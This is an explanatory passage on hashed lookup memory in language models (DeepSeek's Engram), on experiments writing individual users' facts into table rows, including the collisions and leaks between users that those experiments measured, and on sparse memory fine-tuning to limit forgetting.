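DeepSeek's Engram module stores information in large tables, which the model searches using the last few tokens of the text. It has no connection with the estimator in *AI Engram*. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works:

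1. The module takes short phrases from the end of the text so far, such as the last two and last three tokens.
2. Several fixed formulas, called hash functions, turn each phrase into row numbers in different tables.
3. The module joins the vectors in those rows into one memory vector e.
4. It adds αW_V e to the model's internal state, where W_V is a trained matrix and α is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 0 when the retrieved memory doesn't fit the context.

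A hash collision occurs when two phrases select the same row. Collisions are unavoidable because there are far more possible phrases than rows. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which each module has eight tables for each phrase length, with about 16 million rows per table. If the training text contained 1.6 billion different phrases of one length, about 100 of them would share each row of a table.

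Even so, two phrases that collide in one table have only about a 1 in 2.3 million chance of also colliding in any of the other seven. Storage is therefore distributed with very sparse overlap, since each phrase shares individual rows with others but has its own combination of rows. The gate can suppress some of the remaining noise, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that it tends to open for multi-token names and fixed phrases.

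Cheng and colleagues measured overall performance, not interference between individual memories. Their models also contained experts, groups of neurons that process only some tokens. They held total parameters and computation per token fixed, and performance was best when the tables made up 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. In the larger of two test settings, this allocation reduced prediction loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Larger tables left too few experts for computations that depend on context.

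The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash contain 196 billion parameters. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can fetch the rows in advance, and the parameters don't all have to fit in the processors' own memory. Cheng and colleagues report that keeping a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary computer memory added less than 3% overhead.

### Writing one user's facts into the table

In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) tests whether such tables can hold separate facts about individual users. Li trained four small models, ranging from 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters, with Engram tables. A prompt such as "My favorite spice is" selects about 16 rows, and Li adjusts only those rows until the model gives the right answer.

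In the largest model, these edits increased the loss on unrelated text by 0.00005 bits per byte. A LoRA adapter trained on the same facts increased it by 1.78 bits per byte, which more than tripled the loss. The adapter changes how the model processes every input, whereas a row has an effect only when a phrase selects it.

Li also reports that the edits changed nothing at any other position in 16 test prompts. This is weaker evidence than the test on unrelated text, because the prompts apparently ended at the phrase that selects the rows. Earlier positions in a language model can't depend on later ones, so they could not have changed.

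The edits depend on wording rather than meaning. A fact written for "My doctor's name is Dr." also worked for "My GP is Dr.", which also ends in "is Dr.", but not for "Who is my doctor? Dr." This dependence on wording could also cause errors, because "My neighbour's GP is Dr." would select the same rows and might return the name of the user's own doctor. Writing a fact for five different phrasings made all five work, but took five times the resources.

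The model also had trouble combining facts. Li stored pairs of facts, such as the name of a user's doctor and where that doctor works, then asked where the user's doctor works. Recall was 91% when the question ended in the same words as the second fact and 13% when it didn't, although the model could recall almost every fact separately.

### Edits with the same wording collide

Li claims that many users' edits can share one table without loss because their facts occupy different rows. This is roughly true when the facts have different wording, but not when two users store answers to the same question. The results table shows what happened to one user's facts as Li added other sets of facts.

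| Facts in the shared table | Recall of the first user's facts |
|---|---|
| First user only | 66% |
| Facts about a company added | 63% |
| Facts about a second company added | 64% |
| Second user's facts, with the same wording, added | 8% |

Recall of the second user's facts was 67%, because the later edits had overwritten the earlier ones. More hash functions would not prevent this, since identical phrases select the same row in every table. The two companies' facts also interfered with each other, and recall for the first company fell from 28% to 18%. When all users' facts were in one table, 46% of tests for leaks between users returned another user's information.

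Li's recommended system therefore stores each user's rows separately and puts them in the table only while answering that user's request. This prevents users from overwriting each other's memories, but it means those memories are never in the table together. Each user's rows take up about 88 kilobytes for 100 facts, which is still much smaller than a 14.2-megabyte adapter.

Another version included the user's identity in the hash function, much like a context key, so the same phrase selected different rows for different users. With thorough optimisation, leaks fell to 0.5% or less, but recall was only 35 to 46%. Li attributes the low recall to the model never having used those rows for such phrases in training.

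One user's facts can also interfere with each other. In the 339-million-parameter model, recall fell from 68% with 100 facts to 35% with 1,000. When each fact had private rows, recall stayed at 98% or higher in the best models. Li attributes the difference to facts being active together, not to hash collisions. But private rows prevent both, so this comparison doesn't show which one lowered recall.

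### Updating only distinctive slots

Other memory layers learn which slots to use for each token instead of selecting them with a fixed hash function. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of such a layer still causes catastrophic forgetting, even though each token uses only a few slots. Sparse access doesn't prevent interference if new and old text use the same slots.

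The proposed remedy is to update only slots that the new text uses unusually often. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) gives the score for each slot as

score = (c/C) log((N + 1)/(f + 1))

where c is the number of times the current batch reads the slot, C is the batch's total number of reads, and f is how many of N background batches read the slot at least once. Suppose there are 999 background batches. A slot that receives 10% of the current reads but appears in every background batch scores zero. One that receives only 2% of the reads but appears in just nine background batches scores 0.09, so it is updated first.

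The model still reads every slot it selects, including those that training leaves unchanged. Like the reference set in Kwon and colleagues' filter, the background text can protect only the knowledge that it uses. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also treats it as an assumption that updating commonly used slots causes interference.

### What separation gives up

Each of these designs needs some information about which memories to keep apart.

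| Design | Information needed | Main storage cost |
|---|---|---|
| Context keys | The task, during training and use | One sign per input for each task |
| Memorisation sinks | Which texts are copies, during training | Neurons that are switched off after training |
| Personal facts in hashed rows | The user and the expected wording | A large shared table and a small set of rows per user |
| Sparse fine-tuning | Text that represents the knowledge to protect, during training | A memory layer with many slots |

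Separating memories also makes it harder for a network to use what it learned from similar examples on new inputs. Cheung and colleagues tested this with clothing images that rotated slightly at each training step. Giving every step its own random context, 1,000 in all, protected earlier learning less well than using one context for 100 neighbouring steps. It also left less training data for each context and put more models in the same weights. Performance improved when they blended the contexts of neighbouring steps, so that similar images had similar contexts.

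Li found a similar problem with personal facts. On questions that required some reasoning, the largest model answered 23% correctly with only the user's rows added. Adding an adapter trained on other users' questions raised this to 44%, compared with 6% for a separate adapter trained on each user's facts. Storing the facts separately kept them from affecting unrelated text, but the shared adapter that helped the model use them increased the loss on that text by 0.39 bits per byte.
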